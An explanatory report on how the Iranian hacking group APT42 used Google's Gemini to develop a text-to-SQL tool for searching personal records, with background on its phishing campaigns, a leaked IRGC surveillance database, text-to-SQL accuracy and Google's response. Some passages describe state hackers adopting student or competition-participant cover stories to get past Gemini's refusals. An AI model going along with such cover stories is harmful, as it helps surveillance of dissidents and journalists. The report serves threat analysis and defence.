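# APT42's attempt to build a personal-data "Data Processing Agent" with Google's Gemini

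## Who are APT42, and what were they already using Gemini for?

On 5 November 2025 Google reported that APT42, a hacking group that works for the Iranian state, had used its Gemini models to develop and test a tool for querying sensitive personal data. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a survey by Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) of how hackers misuse AI, describes the case in one short paragraph. The tool, a "Data Processing Agent", turned requests in everyday language into database queries. Google disabled the accounts involved.

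A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes prose and computer code in response to instructions. Gemini is Google's family of such models and the assistant built on them. An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools and acting on their results. A database is an organised store of records, usually in tables of rows and columns. Its schema describes the tables and columns but doesn't include the records. For example, a schema might show that a table of phone subscribers has columns for names and numbers, but not the names and numbers themselves. SQL is the standard language for requesting information from a database made of tables.

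### A group that watches individuals

"APT" stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for government-backed hacking. In September 2022, Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, gave the name APT42 to a group it had been tracking as UNC788. In *APT42* (2022), Mandiant traced the group's activity back to at least 2015 and counted more than 30 confirmed operations, with targets in at least 14 countries. The company thought the real number was almost certainly much higher, partly because the group targets personal email accounts and people inside Iran, where outside investigators see little.

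APT42's job is to collect information on people who matter to the Iranian government. These people include current Western officials, former Iranian officials, journalists, academics who study Iran, opposition groups and members of the diaspora. The state had already acted against some of them. In April 2018, for example, the group targeted the Gmail account of an Iranian environmental activist whom the government had previously arrested.

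APT42 also spies on people inside Iran through their phones. Mandiant found that between July 2020 and March 2021, the group infected several dozen Android devices that probably belonged to people living in the country. The operators took call recordings, room audio, images and entire text message inboxes from at least ten of the devices, often daily. The same family of spyware was used again between June and August 2022 against people with ties to universities, reformist politics and human rights work.

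Mandiant reported in 2022 that APT42 mainly broke into the accounts and phones of chosen individuals, whereas other hackers with suspected links to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) had focused on defence companies or on gathering personal data in bulk. The Data Processing Agent, a tool for querying tables of personal records, fits the bulk approach better, so either APT42's work had broadened by 2025 or it had access to data that someone else had collected.

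Mandiant had high confidence that APT42 works for the Iranian state, but only moderate confidence that it works for the IRGC's Intelligence Organization (IRGC-IO), the branch charged with defending the regime against enemies at home and abroad. The second judgement rested on the group's choice of targets, which matches the IRGC-IO's mandate. Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security also has a mandate to spy on the population and on foreign targets, so the match is only suggestive. By May 2024 Mandiant's analysts were giving the IRGC-IO link as their assessment without a confidence level, and Israel's government cyber researchers make the same attribution.

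### Trust first, then the password

APT42 relies mainly on phishing, which means tricking people by message into giving up a password or opening a malicious file. Its operators are unusually patient. In 2021, one posed as a well-known journalist at a US media organisation, asked the target for an interview, and corresponded for 37 days before sending a link to a fake login page. The group also took over the email account of an employee at a US think tank and used it to approach Middle East researchers, US officials and senior members of an Iranian opposition group. The operators then tried to hide this by deleting their messages from the employee's "Sent" folder.

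Human Rights Watch (2022) attributed to APT42 a campaign to steal the passwords of two of its own staff and at least 18 other activists, journalists, researchers, academics, diplomats and politicians who work on the Middle East. It knew of three people whose accounts had been compromised. In those cases, it found, the attackers ran Google Takeout, a service that exports the data in a Google account, and gained access to emails, cloud drives, and contacts and calendars, which also hold a good deal of information about people other than the victim.

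*Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024), Mandiant's fuller history of these operations, describes how APT42 deceived its targets. The group registered web domains that resembled those of real organisations, including one that spelled "Washington" with a q in place of the g. It sent invitations to genuine conferences and shared harmless documents only to win targets' trust. In March 2023, a probably fictitious human rights researcher called "Mona Louri" sent a Google Meet invitation that led to a page asking for the recipient's password.

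Many accounts also require a second proof of identity, such as a code or a tap on the owner's phone. In one intrusion, the operators tried to capture that code with a copied website. When that failed, they sent login prompts to the victim's phone until one worked. During 2022 and 2023, they used such access to take documents from the Microsoft cloud accounts of legal-services firms and non-governmental organisations in the US and Britain. They browsed for files on Iran's foreign affairs, the wider Middle East and the war in Ukraine.

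APT42 followed the same pattern in a newer campaign, which the Israel National Digital Agency, a government body, detected in early September 2025 and named SpearSpecter. The agency judged that the campaign was still running that November. According to The Hacker News (2025), the agency found that APT42 was pursuing senior defence and government officials, and also targeting their relatives to put more pressure on them. The operators pose as someone the target knows or would trust, usually on WhatsApp, and invite the target to a prestigious conference or an important meeting.

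The next step depends on the target's value. In Ynetnews' *New Iranian cyber campaign targets Israeli officials with deep social engineering*, the agency's researchers explain that less valuable targets get a fake meeting page that captures their login details. For the most valuable targets, the attackers aim to install TAMECAT, a backdoor (a program that gives an outsider lasting control of a computer). It can copy Outlook mailboxes, take data from web browsers and capture the screen every 15 seconds.

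SpearSpecter seems to differ from APT42's earlier work mainly in degree, with more effort going into lasting access to a few senior people. Mandiant's record shows that the group was spending weeks on single targets in 2021 and was already using stolen credentials to reach victims' colleagues and relatives. The group had also sent TAMECAT to almost 150 email addresses in September 2021. This history makes it hard to accept Ynetnews's description of SpearSpecter as a shift away from broad, indiscriminate attacks.

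APT42 also appears to divide its work among sub-groups. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (June 2025) described a separate phishing campaign against Israeli journalists, security experts and computer science professors, in which some of the attackers posed as assistants to technology executives. Yaniv Goldman, a researcher at the Israeli agency, told The Hacker News that the APT42 sub-group behind that campaign concentrates on stealing passwords, while the SpearSpecter team, a different sub-group, relies more on malware. Google did not say which part of APT42 was using Gemini.

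### Why the names do not line up

Check Point calls these hackers "Educated Manticore", and they have a dozen other names. Each security firm names the activity it sees through its own customers and sensors, and uses that evidence to decide what belongs to the same group. The name "Charming Kitten" is ambiguous because many firms and news outlets use it for both APT42 and a second group, APT35.

Google treats APT42 and APT35 as separate groups. Mandiant judged with moderate confidence that both work for the IRGC but under different missions, and perhaps through different contractors. It said APT35 ran long, expensive operations against military, diplomatic and government staff and against industries such as energy and telecommunications, while APT42 tracked people who mattered to domestic politics, foreign policy and the stability of the regime. The groups had used two of the same malicious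 programs, but Mandiant saw no similarity in the servers behind those programs or in how each group used them. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT42* (2025), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of hacking groups, also treats APT42 as distinct from the group it calls Magic Hound, despite overlaps in behaviour and software.

Other firms group APT42 with APT35. Microsoft uses "Mint Sandstorm" as a composite name for several sub-groups with ties to the same organisation, and its reporting overlaps with both APT35 and APT42. DomainTools, a firm that analysed a leak of internal files from an Iranian hacking unit, treats APT35, Charming Kitten and APT42 as names for a single IRGC-IO cluster. Because firms disagree about these names, evidence about "Charming Kitten" may not apply to the people who were using Gemini.

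Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, changed APT42's name to CALANQUE ION and APT35's to RICH ION but kept them as separate groups. "ION" marks groups from Iran.

### How Google can see any of this

Gemini runs on Google's computers, so a hacker who uses it leaves records with the company. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) already tracks state-backed groups and their infrastructure through technical signals, and it looks for the same signals among the users of Google's services. When an account matches a known group, investigators can study what its user typed. For GTIG's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), the January study that set the baseline for this case, analysts read prompts themselves and also used language models to help sift them.

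In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that another Iranian group, often called MuddyWater, had accidentally revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained them. Google used both to disrupt the wider campaign.

This method catches only accounts that GTIG can connect to a group it already knows. Google doesn't have the same view of APT42's use of other companies' models, or of models the group runs on its own machines. When someone does use Gemini, Google can't tell from the conversation alone what they later did with the answer.

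### What APT42 used Gemini for before the agent

The January 2025 study covered use of the Gemini web application during 2024, a Google spokesperson told TechTarget for *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. GTIG found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries on the service. The heaviest users were Iranian groups. GTIG counted more than ten of them, and APT42 accounted for "over 30%" of their use. Google gave no count of prompts or accounts with that figure, so it doesn't show how much APT42 used Gemini in total.

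APT42 used Gemini mostly for research, writing and translation. It looked up policy and defence experts and organisations of interest. It had Gemini draft phishing material on cybersecurity themes, tailor text to a US defence organisation, and translate into fluent English. It also asked for explanations of US-made aerospace systems and read up on the Israel-Hamas conflict and China's defence industry.

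APT42 also used Gemini for more technical work, researching publicly known software flaws. It asked for a list of the critical vulnerabilities of 2023 and about particular products, including those of Mikrotik and Atlassian. Google is not quite consistent about how much of the group's activity this research made up. It describes the activity as reflecting a focus on phishing, yet also says that "the majority" of the group's efforts went into vulnerability research. APT42 also asked for help with training material on how attackers can use AI in their operations, which suggests that someone in the group was thinking about uses of AI beyond writing emails.

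None of the January passages on APT42 mentions building software. Google's list for Iranian groups as a whole does include coding, and one item resembles the later tool on a smaller scale. It describes scripts to collect visitors' internet addresses and browser details and store them in a database. Google did not name the group responsible.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that state hackers were "finding productivity gains but not yet developing novel capabilities". Gemini helped with ordinary jobs such as summarising, explaining and simple coding, but refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests. Attempts to get round the refusals with publicly available trick prompts failed. Google was assessing its own product, and although it could see the drafts, it had no measure of whether better English made more people click. Fluent writing in a target's language may be worth more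 to APT42 than "productivity" suggests, because the group relies on weeks of believable correspondence.

By November 2025, APT42's use of Gemini had changed little. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT42 was still using it to write phishing messages, often in the name of someone at a prominent think tank, with security technology, event invitations or geopolitics as the lure. The invitations resemble those in SpearSpecter, which was under way at the time, though Google did not connect the two. APT42 also used Gemini to translate articles and messages with specialised vocabulary, do general research, and continue researching Israeli defence. In all of these tasks, Gemini produced text for a person to read, correct or send. The "Data Processing Agent" was the first software that Google publicly said APT42 had tried to build with Gemini.

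## What did APT42 try to build, and how would it work?

### What Google reported

In a four-sentence account of the tool, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that APT42 "attempted to build" it and misused Gemini to "develop and test" it. "Attempted" leaves open whether APT42 finished it. "Test" implies that something existed to test, but that could have been a working program or a few trial questions typed into a chat window.

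The tool was meant to "derive insights from sensitive personal data" by writing SQL for its users, so it would search records that someone already held. Google does not describe it as breaking into accounts or collecting new data. Such a tool would most help analysts who have access to a database but can't write SQL.

APT42 gave Gemini schemas for "several distinct data types". Google said the queries were meant to find the owner of a phone number, follow a person's travel, and list people who share certain attributes. It called these queries "complex", which fits the travel searches better than the phone lookup, since finding a number's owner takes one line of SQL if a single table holds both names and numbers. The schemas don't prove that APT42 had the data, because a developer can write a schema for a database that is still empty.

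A diagram accompanying the paragraph in GTIG (2025) describes a "platform using PII" (personally identifiable information) to learn about the "asset ownership, location, demographics, and behavior" of "persons of interest". The diagram adds ownership and behaviour, but Google did not explain whether "assets" meant phones, cars, property or something else. The diagram covers two stages of an attack, reconnaissance (studying targets) and delivery (getting a malicious message to them). The platform fits the first, so Google probably saw it as a way to choose or study targets.

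Google also attached a note comparing the activity to its January findings about "productivity vs. novel capabilities". It attached an identical note to its accounts of a suspected Chinese group and a North Korean one, so the note is weak evidence of how Google judged this tool.

### What Google left out

Google did not publish:

- the dates of the work, the prompts, or the Gemini model and product that APT42 used;
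- the source and size of the data, or whether APT42 had any data at all;
- whether actual records reached Gemini as well as schemas;
- whether the finished tool would have relied on Gemini;
- whether the tool worked;
- whether Gemini ever refused to help.

The phrase "develop and test" leaves unclear whether the finished tool would have relied on Gemini. Gemini could have helped a programmer write software that then used another model, or the finished software could have sent every question to Gemini. Google wrote that APT42 supplied the schemas to perform the queries, which suggests that Gemini wrote SQL at least during testing, but doesn't show what APT42 planned for the final version.

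Elsewhere in the report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described how Gemini refused some requests from a Chinese group and from the Iranian group MuddyWater, and how the hackers then posed as competition participants or students to get help. It mentioned no refusal or cover story in APT42's case. Gemini may have complied, since a request for a query over a table of phone subscribers looks much like routine work at a phone company. But Google may also have left refusals out of its very short account of APT42's work.

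### From a question to a query

Programmers call the translation of everyday questions into SQL "text-to-SQL". *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) formally defines the task as finding the query *Q* with the highest probability Pr(*Q* | *q*, *S*), given a question *q* and a database schema *S*. Running that query should return what the person wanted to know.

Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, built such a system for Chicago's public crime records, a database of 8.6 million incidents. The simpler of their two versions works in four steps:

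1. The software reads the table definitions from the database.
2. It sends them to a language model along with the user's question, and the model writes a query.
3. The database runs the query.
4. The model receives the first ten rows of the result and writes an answer in plain English.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The model must match the words of the question to the right tables and columns, work out how the tables connect, and add the right conditions.

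The example below is an invented illustration, not a reconstruction of APT42's tool. A small library keeps three tables. The first, `members`, holds its readers:

| member_id | name | town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Leeds |
| 2 | Ben | York |
| 3 | Carla | Leeds |

The second, `books`, holds its stock:

| book_id | title | subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | First Openings | chess |
| 11 | Simple Endgames | chess |
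| 12 | Garden Birds | nature |

The third, `loans`, records who borrowed what:

| member_id | book_id | month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | March |
| 1 | 11 | March |
| 2 | 10 | March |
| 3 | 12 | March |

A librarian asks how many people in Leeds borrowed a chess book in March. The model receives the question and the names of the tables and columns, and writes:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT members.member_id)
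FROM members
JOIN loans ON loans.member_id = members.member_id
JOIN books ON books.book_id = loans.book_id
WHERE members.town = 'Leeds'
  AND books.subject = 'chess'
  AND loans.month = 'March';
```

The two `JOIN` lines connect each loan to a reader and a book through shared columns. The `WHERE` conditions keep only loans of chess books to Leeds readers in March. `COUNT(DISTINCT ...)` then counts each reader once. The result is 1 because only Ana qualifies. The model can put this result into a sentence.

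The searches Google described use the same basic operations. A shared column can connect a phone number to a person, just as `member_id` connects a loan to a reader. To find people with something in common, a query applies a set of conditions and returns names instead of a count.

In the library example, the model can write the query without receiving any of the library's data. If it also writes the answer, as in the Chicago system, the software has to send it some of the results. APT42's tool would therefore have had to pass personal records to Google's computers if Gemini wrote the answers, but not if it only wrote the queries.

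### When the query runs but the answer is wrong

Some errors are obvious because the database rejects the query. When Rao and colleagues gave their model a one-sentence instruction, a third of the simple version's queries failed to run, usually because the model had left out the quotation marks that the database needs around upper-case column names. Adding written rules about the database raised the share of correct results from 62% to 93%. Their fuller version checked each query and sent any error message back to the model for another try. All 160 queries that had failed the first check then ran, though they did not necessarily return correct results.

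A query that runs but returns the wrong answer is harder to catch, because it produces no error message. If the model leaves `DISTINCT` out of the library query, the database returns 2, because Ana borrowed two books. If the model writes "Chess" with a capital letter, many databases return 0.

Retrying doesn't help much with this kind of mistake. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) describes queries that ran but returned wrong results because the model mixed up similarly named columns or lacked specialist knowledge, and the system's self-correction step did not fix them. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports that queries often ran successfully but returned only zeros, blanks or nothing at all, because the model had information about the structure of the tables but not the values in them. Someone searching for a person couldn't tell such an empty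 result from one that meant the person wasn't in the data.

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that models also make up plausible-looking column names, joins and filters. It cites an analysis of 4,602 incorrect queries in which misread questions or schemas accounted for 36.1% of the errors on one widely used test. Some questions are ambiguous. Dave and colleagues give the example of "name" in a film database, which could mean an actor's name or a director's.

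People who write SQL for a living make similar mistakes. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues checked the reference answers that human annotators had written for two standard tests. One query was meant to find the weather within five kilometres of a point but swapped the latitude and longitude, so it searched the wrong place. Others left out a condition, counted the same row several times after joining tables, or cut off the last day of a date range. Errors like these would matter in a search of travel records, which depends on place and date.

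A user who can read SQL might spot such an error in the query, but text-to-SQL tools are mainly for people who can't read SQL and see only the answer. The tools therefore tend to spread access to data faster than the ability to check the results.

### How accurate these systems are

Researchers often measure accuracy on BIRD, a set of 12,751 questions with reference queries over 95 databases in fields from sport to healthcare. It tests whether a system can handle large schemas, realistic data and questions that need background knowledge. A query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query.

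Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that humans score 92.96% on the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, and that the top leaderboard score has risen from just under 70% in 2024 to 82%. It adds that the general-purpose models GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s, though at high cost. Gemini-SQL2, a specialised Google system, scored 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

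In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu and Choi (2026) closed the remaining gap with human performance on a corrected subset of BIRD. They trained an open model, Kimi-K2.6, on about 2,500 questions that experts had checked and corrected where necessary. It reached 93.0% when it wrote 16 candidate queries per question and the software chose among them by agreement. The human score comes from a different set of BIRD questions, so the comparison is approximate.

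Spider 2.0 is closer to the databases of a large company. According to XLANG Lab, it has 632 problems from real business use, in databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. A problem can take several queries, some over 100 lines long, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved only 17.1% of them. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a 547-question version that comes with prepared documentation, the top system on the leaderboard now scores 90.31, while a basic agent using Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 13.89. APT42 did its work before November 2025, on a Gemini model that Google did not name, so the tools available to it were probably worse at querying difficult databases than the best systems of 2026.

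The benchmarks themselves are unreliable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports error rates of 52.8% for a subset of BIRD and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. In an earlier audit, Jin and colleagues found errors in 48 of 100 BIRD examples. Correcting them raised one system's score from 62% to 81% and moved it from fourth to first among the five tested. Some wrong queries also pass because they happen to return the right result on the test data. Zhu and Choi found an average false-positive rate of 32.8% when they graded queries by their results alone during training.

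How well APT42's agent worked would have depended heavily on the database. The Chicago system had only four tables. With written rules and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), its simple version answered every easy question correctly. Looking up a phone number in a tidy database is about as easy as those questions. Joining travel, phone and identity records from different sources, with names spelled in different ways, would be much harder.

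### Was it an agent?

Developers use "agent" loosely. Rao and colleagues call both of their systems agents, even though the simple one runs through its four steps in order and stops if the query fails. By contrast, Su, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-SQL Revisited*, reserve "agentic" for systems with a controller that decides what to do next based on earlier results. They rank these as the most autonomous text-to-SQL systems, followed by those that make a fixed series of model calls and then those that make a single call.

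In the library example, a translator can answer how many people in Leeds borrowed a chess book in March. An agent in the narrower sense could take on a vaguer task, such as finding out why chess loans fell in April. It might compare the two months, find that loans fell only in Leeds, and then run another query to see which readers had stopped borrowing. With personal data, such a loop could carry out a chain of searches that an analyst would otherwise have to plan one by one.

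Adding components doesn't always improve the answers, though. Once Rao and colleagues had added written rules to the prompt, their simple version returned the right result for 92% of questions on average and the fuller one for 87%. The fuller version's filter for irrelevant questions wrongly rejected eight of the 96 questions, including one about which year had the most homicides.

Google's description of a tool that "converts natural language requests into SQL queries" fits a simple translator. Google's diagram uses the word "Platform", which suggests something larger, and the name "Data Processing Agent" suggests a tool that checks the result of one query and decides whether to run another. Google did not explain either term, say who chose the name, or describe any such checking step. APT42 may have planned one, but based on Google's account, the name could refer to a tool that only translates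 a question into a query.

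## What data could it have searched, and who could have been harmed?

Google did not identify the data behind APT42's tool or say where it came from, but the three searches it described give some idea of what the data contained. Finding the owner of a phone number takes a list of subscribers. Following a person's travel takes records of flights, border crossings or phone locations. Listing people with shared attributes takes details such as age, job or home town.

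The Iranian state can get some of this without hacking anyone. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) lists the surveillance systems the state controls, including a registry of communication devices, a system for telecommunication inquiries and an archive of intercepted data. APT42 also had the emails, contacts and phone recordings it had stolen from its victims, though much of that is text and audio rather than rows in a table.

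Documents from Department 40, an IRGC-IO cyber unit, leaked in autumn 2025 and are the most detailed public evidence of the personal data that the IRGC-IO holds.

### The Department 40 leak

Ynetnews' *Iran's 'Department 40'* reports that a group calling itself Kitten Busters posted stolen documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. The fullest account of them is Iran International's *Charming Kitten exposed*, published on 21 November 2025, which draws on leaked documents and one unnamed source. Iran International is a news outlet critical of the Iranian government, and Ynetnews calls it an "opposition outlet".

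Department 40 belongs to Unit 1500, the counterintelligence arm of the IRGC-IO. Iran International reviewed the identities of about 60 of the department's agents, who formally work for three front companies. The leaked charts show a group of hackers and two other teams, the "Brothers" and the "Sisters". The Brothers' duties include collecting information from foreign government institutions, and the Sisters' include collecting intelligence "for assassination operations".

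The security firm CloudSEK has high confidence in the leak. It cites Bitcoin payments that match public transaction records, server passwords that still worked, and source code for malware that another firm had analysed in 2023. It warns that parts of the material remain unverified. These checks support the files on hacking tools and payments better than they support the claims about the unit's main database, Kashef.

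### How Kashef connects people

The leaked material includes a video of a confidential presentation of version 3 of Kashef ("revealer"), which went into use in June 2022. According to Iran International, agents could use it to look up Iranians' phone numbers, call and text message records, social media activity, home and work addresses, and patterns of movement. Nariman Gharib, a cybersecurity analyst, told the outlet that databases stolen by the unit's hackers also go into Kashef.

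An agent starts with a person of interest and looks for people connected to them. According to Holistic Resilience, Kashef combines phone records, location data, airline passenger lists and stolen databases into a network of the person's relatives, frequent contacts, past journeys and places. This description relies on Iran International and Gharib, so it does not independently confirm what they reported.

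Neither account explains the software, but links like these need little more than a detail that two records share. A call record contains two numbers, so it connects two people. A passenger list connects everyone on the same flight, and location records connect phones that were in the same place at the same time. Frequent calls mean much more than a shared flight, because two people who often call each other probably know each other, while a flight can connect 150 strangers.

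Kashef also alerts agents when two phone numbers of interest appear in one location. The alert could reveal a private meeting or flag two people who happened to pass through the same railway station. Iran International does not say how close the phones must be or how quickly the alert arrives.

### The airlines, the police and the Istanbul plot

Department 40's internal reports describe break-ins at the airlines FlyDubai and EgyptAir, the Abu Dhabi and Fujairah police, the Azerbaijani energy company SOCAR and the municipality of Russeifa in Jordan. The hackers first failed to reach police records in the United Arab Emirates, so they targeted a contractor that worked with the police. The organisations did not immediately respond to Iran International's questions. Ynetnews reports that the unit hacked airlines to learn when Israelis and Iranian dissidents would arrive.

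DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), an analysis of the same leak, also describes attacks on telecommunications and aviation targets across the Middle East, and surveillance of "regime opponents" inside and outside Iran. According to *Additional Materials*, a guide to some of the files, the leak also included material from the Dubai police, but this was two documents totaling 13 pages, not a copy of a police database.

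It is unclear how much the hackers took, and most of the evidence comes from their own reports. DomainTools found that staff filed monthly performance reviews and that supervisors tracked results such as the number of passwords captured. Staff working under such a system have a reason to exaggerate their break-ins.

The most serious allegation, which the unnamed source made to Iran International, is that Department 40 helped gather information for a failed plot in Istanbul in 2022 to kill Israeli tourists, a former Israeli consul and his partner. Turkish media reported at the time that the authorities had arrested five Iranians and seized two pistols and silencers. Iran denied any role, and its foreign ministry spokesman called Israel's accusation "ridiculous".

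The documents support parts of this story but never mention the plot. They list intelligence for assassinations among the unit's priorities, and one report says that agents targeted medical centres in Turkey that Israelis visit. Ynetnews links the unit to an Istanbul attack that killed eight people, whereas Iran International describes only failed attempts. Version 3 of Kashef went into use in the same month that Israel told its citizens in Istanbul to lock themselves in or leave, but Iran International does not say that agents used Kashef in the plot.

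### Did APT42 build its tool for Kashef?

There are two reasons to suspect a connection. Mandiant assesses that APT42 works for the IRGC-IO, the parent organisation of Department 40, and the searches that Google described closely resemble what Kashef reportedly does:

| Search that Google described | Closest reported feature of Kashef |
|---|---|
| Find the owner of a phone number | Holds Iranians' phone numbers and addresses |
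| Follow a person's travel | Holds flight histories and patterns of movement |
| List people with shared attributes | Finds people connected by calls, flights or locations |

The third match is the loosest, because people can share an attribute such as age or profession without being connected.

But no public evidence ties the tool to Kashef, and almost any security service with phone and travel records would want to run these searches. Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude, the company's AI model, to design a system that could monitor all the country's mobile networks and compile files on individuals.

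Iran also has other databases that would fit. Anthropic found two Iranian units using Claude to work on a central surveillance system called Arman. One of them claimed to maintain a database of Iranians' identity records and to have profiled 6,388 people in one year. An APT42 developer could have been using data from a system like that, a stolen database that never went into Kashef, or no real data.

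It is also unclear from the group names whether Kashef and the Data Processing Agent came from the same team, because Iran International identifies Department 40 with "Charming Kitten", which can mean either APT42 or APT35. If Google Threat Intelligence Group is right to separate the two groups and the leaked files belong to APT35, then Kashef and the agent came from different teams, though the teams could still have shared data.

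Google's silence about Kashef is weak evidence against a link, because Google published its finding about two weeks before Iran International described the database. Kashef is a good example of the records APT42 might have had, but there is too little evidence to identify it as the database the tool was meant to search.

### What a language model would add

Kashef was linking phone and travel records about 18 months before Google released Gemini in December 2023. If Holistic Resilience's description is right, a human agent could already enter a person's identity and get back a network of contacts without writing any SQL. A language model would add little to routine searches like that.

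A text-to-SQL tool would help more with questions that the designers of a database did not expect. A search form offers a fixed set of options, and anyone who wants something else has to ask a programmer. With the tool, an analyst could ask the question directly, look at the answer and ask another question.

A model could also help with newly stolen data. An airline and a police force organise their records differently, so someone has to work out which columns correspond before searching both. A model given both schemas can suggest how to connect them. Google says APT42 supplied schemas for "several distinct data types", which fits this use but doesn't show that the data came from different organisations.

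Some evidence suggests that Iranian surveillance staff need this kind of help. The two units that Anthropic found shared no code or personnel, yet they independently used Claude to solve the same technical and usability problems with the central system. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target.

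That fits APT42, which was pursuing dissidents, journalists and officials long before it used Gemini. But faster searches can still draw in more people. If each unusual query takes a programmer an afternoon, an office will probably save its queries for people it already suspects, whereas an analyst who can run one in a minute can do so on a hunch.

### Who could have been harmed

Google reported no victims of the tool. The Department 40 documents describe a similar system, Kashef, which according to Iran International held detailed information on Iranians with a second nationality, embassy staff, journalists and employees of companies with foreign links. Department 40 also compiled profiles of foreigners, including Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency who had worked on Iran's nuclear programme.

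Sources disagree about how much danger these people were in. Gharib called Kashef "a cyber capability designed to support assassination operations". Iran International reviewed the documents and found that the purpose of collecting the information was often unclear and that in many cases the unit did not seem to intend physical harm.

A person could also become a target just by writing to someone already under surveillance. After hacking a foreigner's email account, a Department 40 employee told senior officials that many of the messages involved Iranians or dual nationals, who could become new targets.

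A surveillance report that Iran International reproduced shows how shared attributes can create suspicion. In December 2022, a woman in a chador wrote slogans on a wall at about 9:40 on two successive Sundays. After an alert from a "monitoring system", the watchers followed her to a house and saw several women in similar clothes go in at around the same time. The report suggested, based on the women's clothing, the time and the address, that they were holding a gathering or that the house was a safe house for "team activities".

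Khalifa (2026), in *Überwachungsprojekt nimmt Iraner:innen im Ausland ins Visier*, describes another threat to Iranians abroad, a website called Elaaj that publishes their personal data and asks the public to send in more. It reportedly has profiles of about 1,600 people, some with photographs, jobs and whereabouts. Nobody has disclosed who runs the site or how it got the data, and nothing connects it to APT42. It does show how harmful accurate records can be, since a dissident is in more danger if the published address is correct.

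Wrong matches would endanger a different and probably much larger group. Suppose that a database covers 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are people the state is really looking for. An analyst asks for everyone who fits a certain pattern of journeys and contacts. The resulting filter finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. All these numbers are invented, but they show what happens when targets are rare:

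| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 other travellers | about 5,000 | about 994,900 |

Only 90 of the roughly 5,090 people on the list are targets, so each person on it has about a 1.8% chance of being one. The filter is wrong about only a small share of travellers, but there are so many travellers that its mistakes far outnumber the correct matches. For half the list to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about 90 people, or 0.009% of the other travellers.

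Combining sources can make the list more accurate. Suppose the analyst runs the 5,090 names through a second filter, based on phone records, that has the same error rates. If the two filters' mistakes are independent, 81 targets and about 25 other people remain, so roughly three-quarters of the remaining people are targets. The calculation fails if both filters make the same mistake. For example, a traveller who shares a name with a dissident might be confused with that person in both sets of records.

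A faulty query could make the list much longer, for example if the model left out one of the analyst's conditions. A careful office would check the names before acting on them. If a unit of 60, about the size of Department 40, divided up the original 5,090 names, each employee would have about 85 people to investigate. Checking even one innocent traveller could mean reading that person's messages and looking into their family and friends.

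## Did Google's response stop APT42, and how does the case compare with others?

Google closed the accounts behind the Data Processing Agent, but APT42 was still using Gemini in 2026. The public record does not show whether the group kept working on the tool.

### What Google did

Google Threat Intelligence Group said it disabled the accounts and that Google DeepMind, the company's AI research lab, used the investigators' findings to strengthen the model and its classifiers, which are filters that flag prompts or answers that look like misuse. Unlike disabling an account, changing the model or its filters affects every user, so it might also stop other groups from trying the same thing.

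Google said the changes would let Gemini refuse to help with "these types of attacks", but gave no example of a request that Gemini would now refuse and no figures on how well the changes worked. Google used the same stock note for other groups' cases, so it gives little information about what DeepMind changed because of APT42.

Google had gone further against MuddyWater, which accidentally revealed a server address that let the company disrupt the group's operations outside Gemini. In APT42's case, Google did not report taking down any servers or recovering any data.

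### Why the prompts look ordinary

A phone company employee looking up a customer's number needs the same SQL as a spy looking up a dissident's. The harm depends on who is asking and what they will do to the person they find, and neither has to appear in the prompt. The schema sometimes hints at the purpose. A column called "opposition party" would be a strong hint, unlike "passenger number" or "departure date". Google did not publish APT42's schemas, so outsiders can't judge how suspicious they looked.

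Google's investigators met this problem in other cases too. When the Chinese group posed as a participant in a hacking competition, the investigators noted that the prompts would have been harmless coming from a real participant. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a North Korean group that used Gemini to research job roles and salaries at defence companies, as recruiters routinely do. It also found malware that used Gemini to generate pieces of code through prompts that were not malicious in themselves. Morris writes in *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups* that such activity resembles common business use of AI.

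A filter that refused every request to link a person to a phone number would mostly block phone companies, hospitals and airlines. Information about the account is therefore probably more useful than the wording of the prompt for detecting a tool like APT42's. Joyce (2025), the vice-president in charge of Google Threat Intelligence, writes in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that knowledge of government-backed groups and their campaigns can supply the context needed to recognise misuse. That context is missing when an account has no visible tie to a known group.

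### What closing accounts cannot do

Closing the accounts would have stopped the tool only if the tool sent each question to Gemini, and then only until APT42 found new accounts or another model. If Gemini just helped write the software, any code APT42 had saved would still run.

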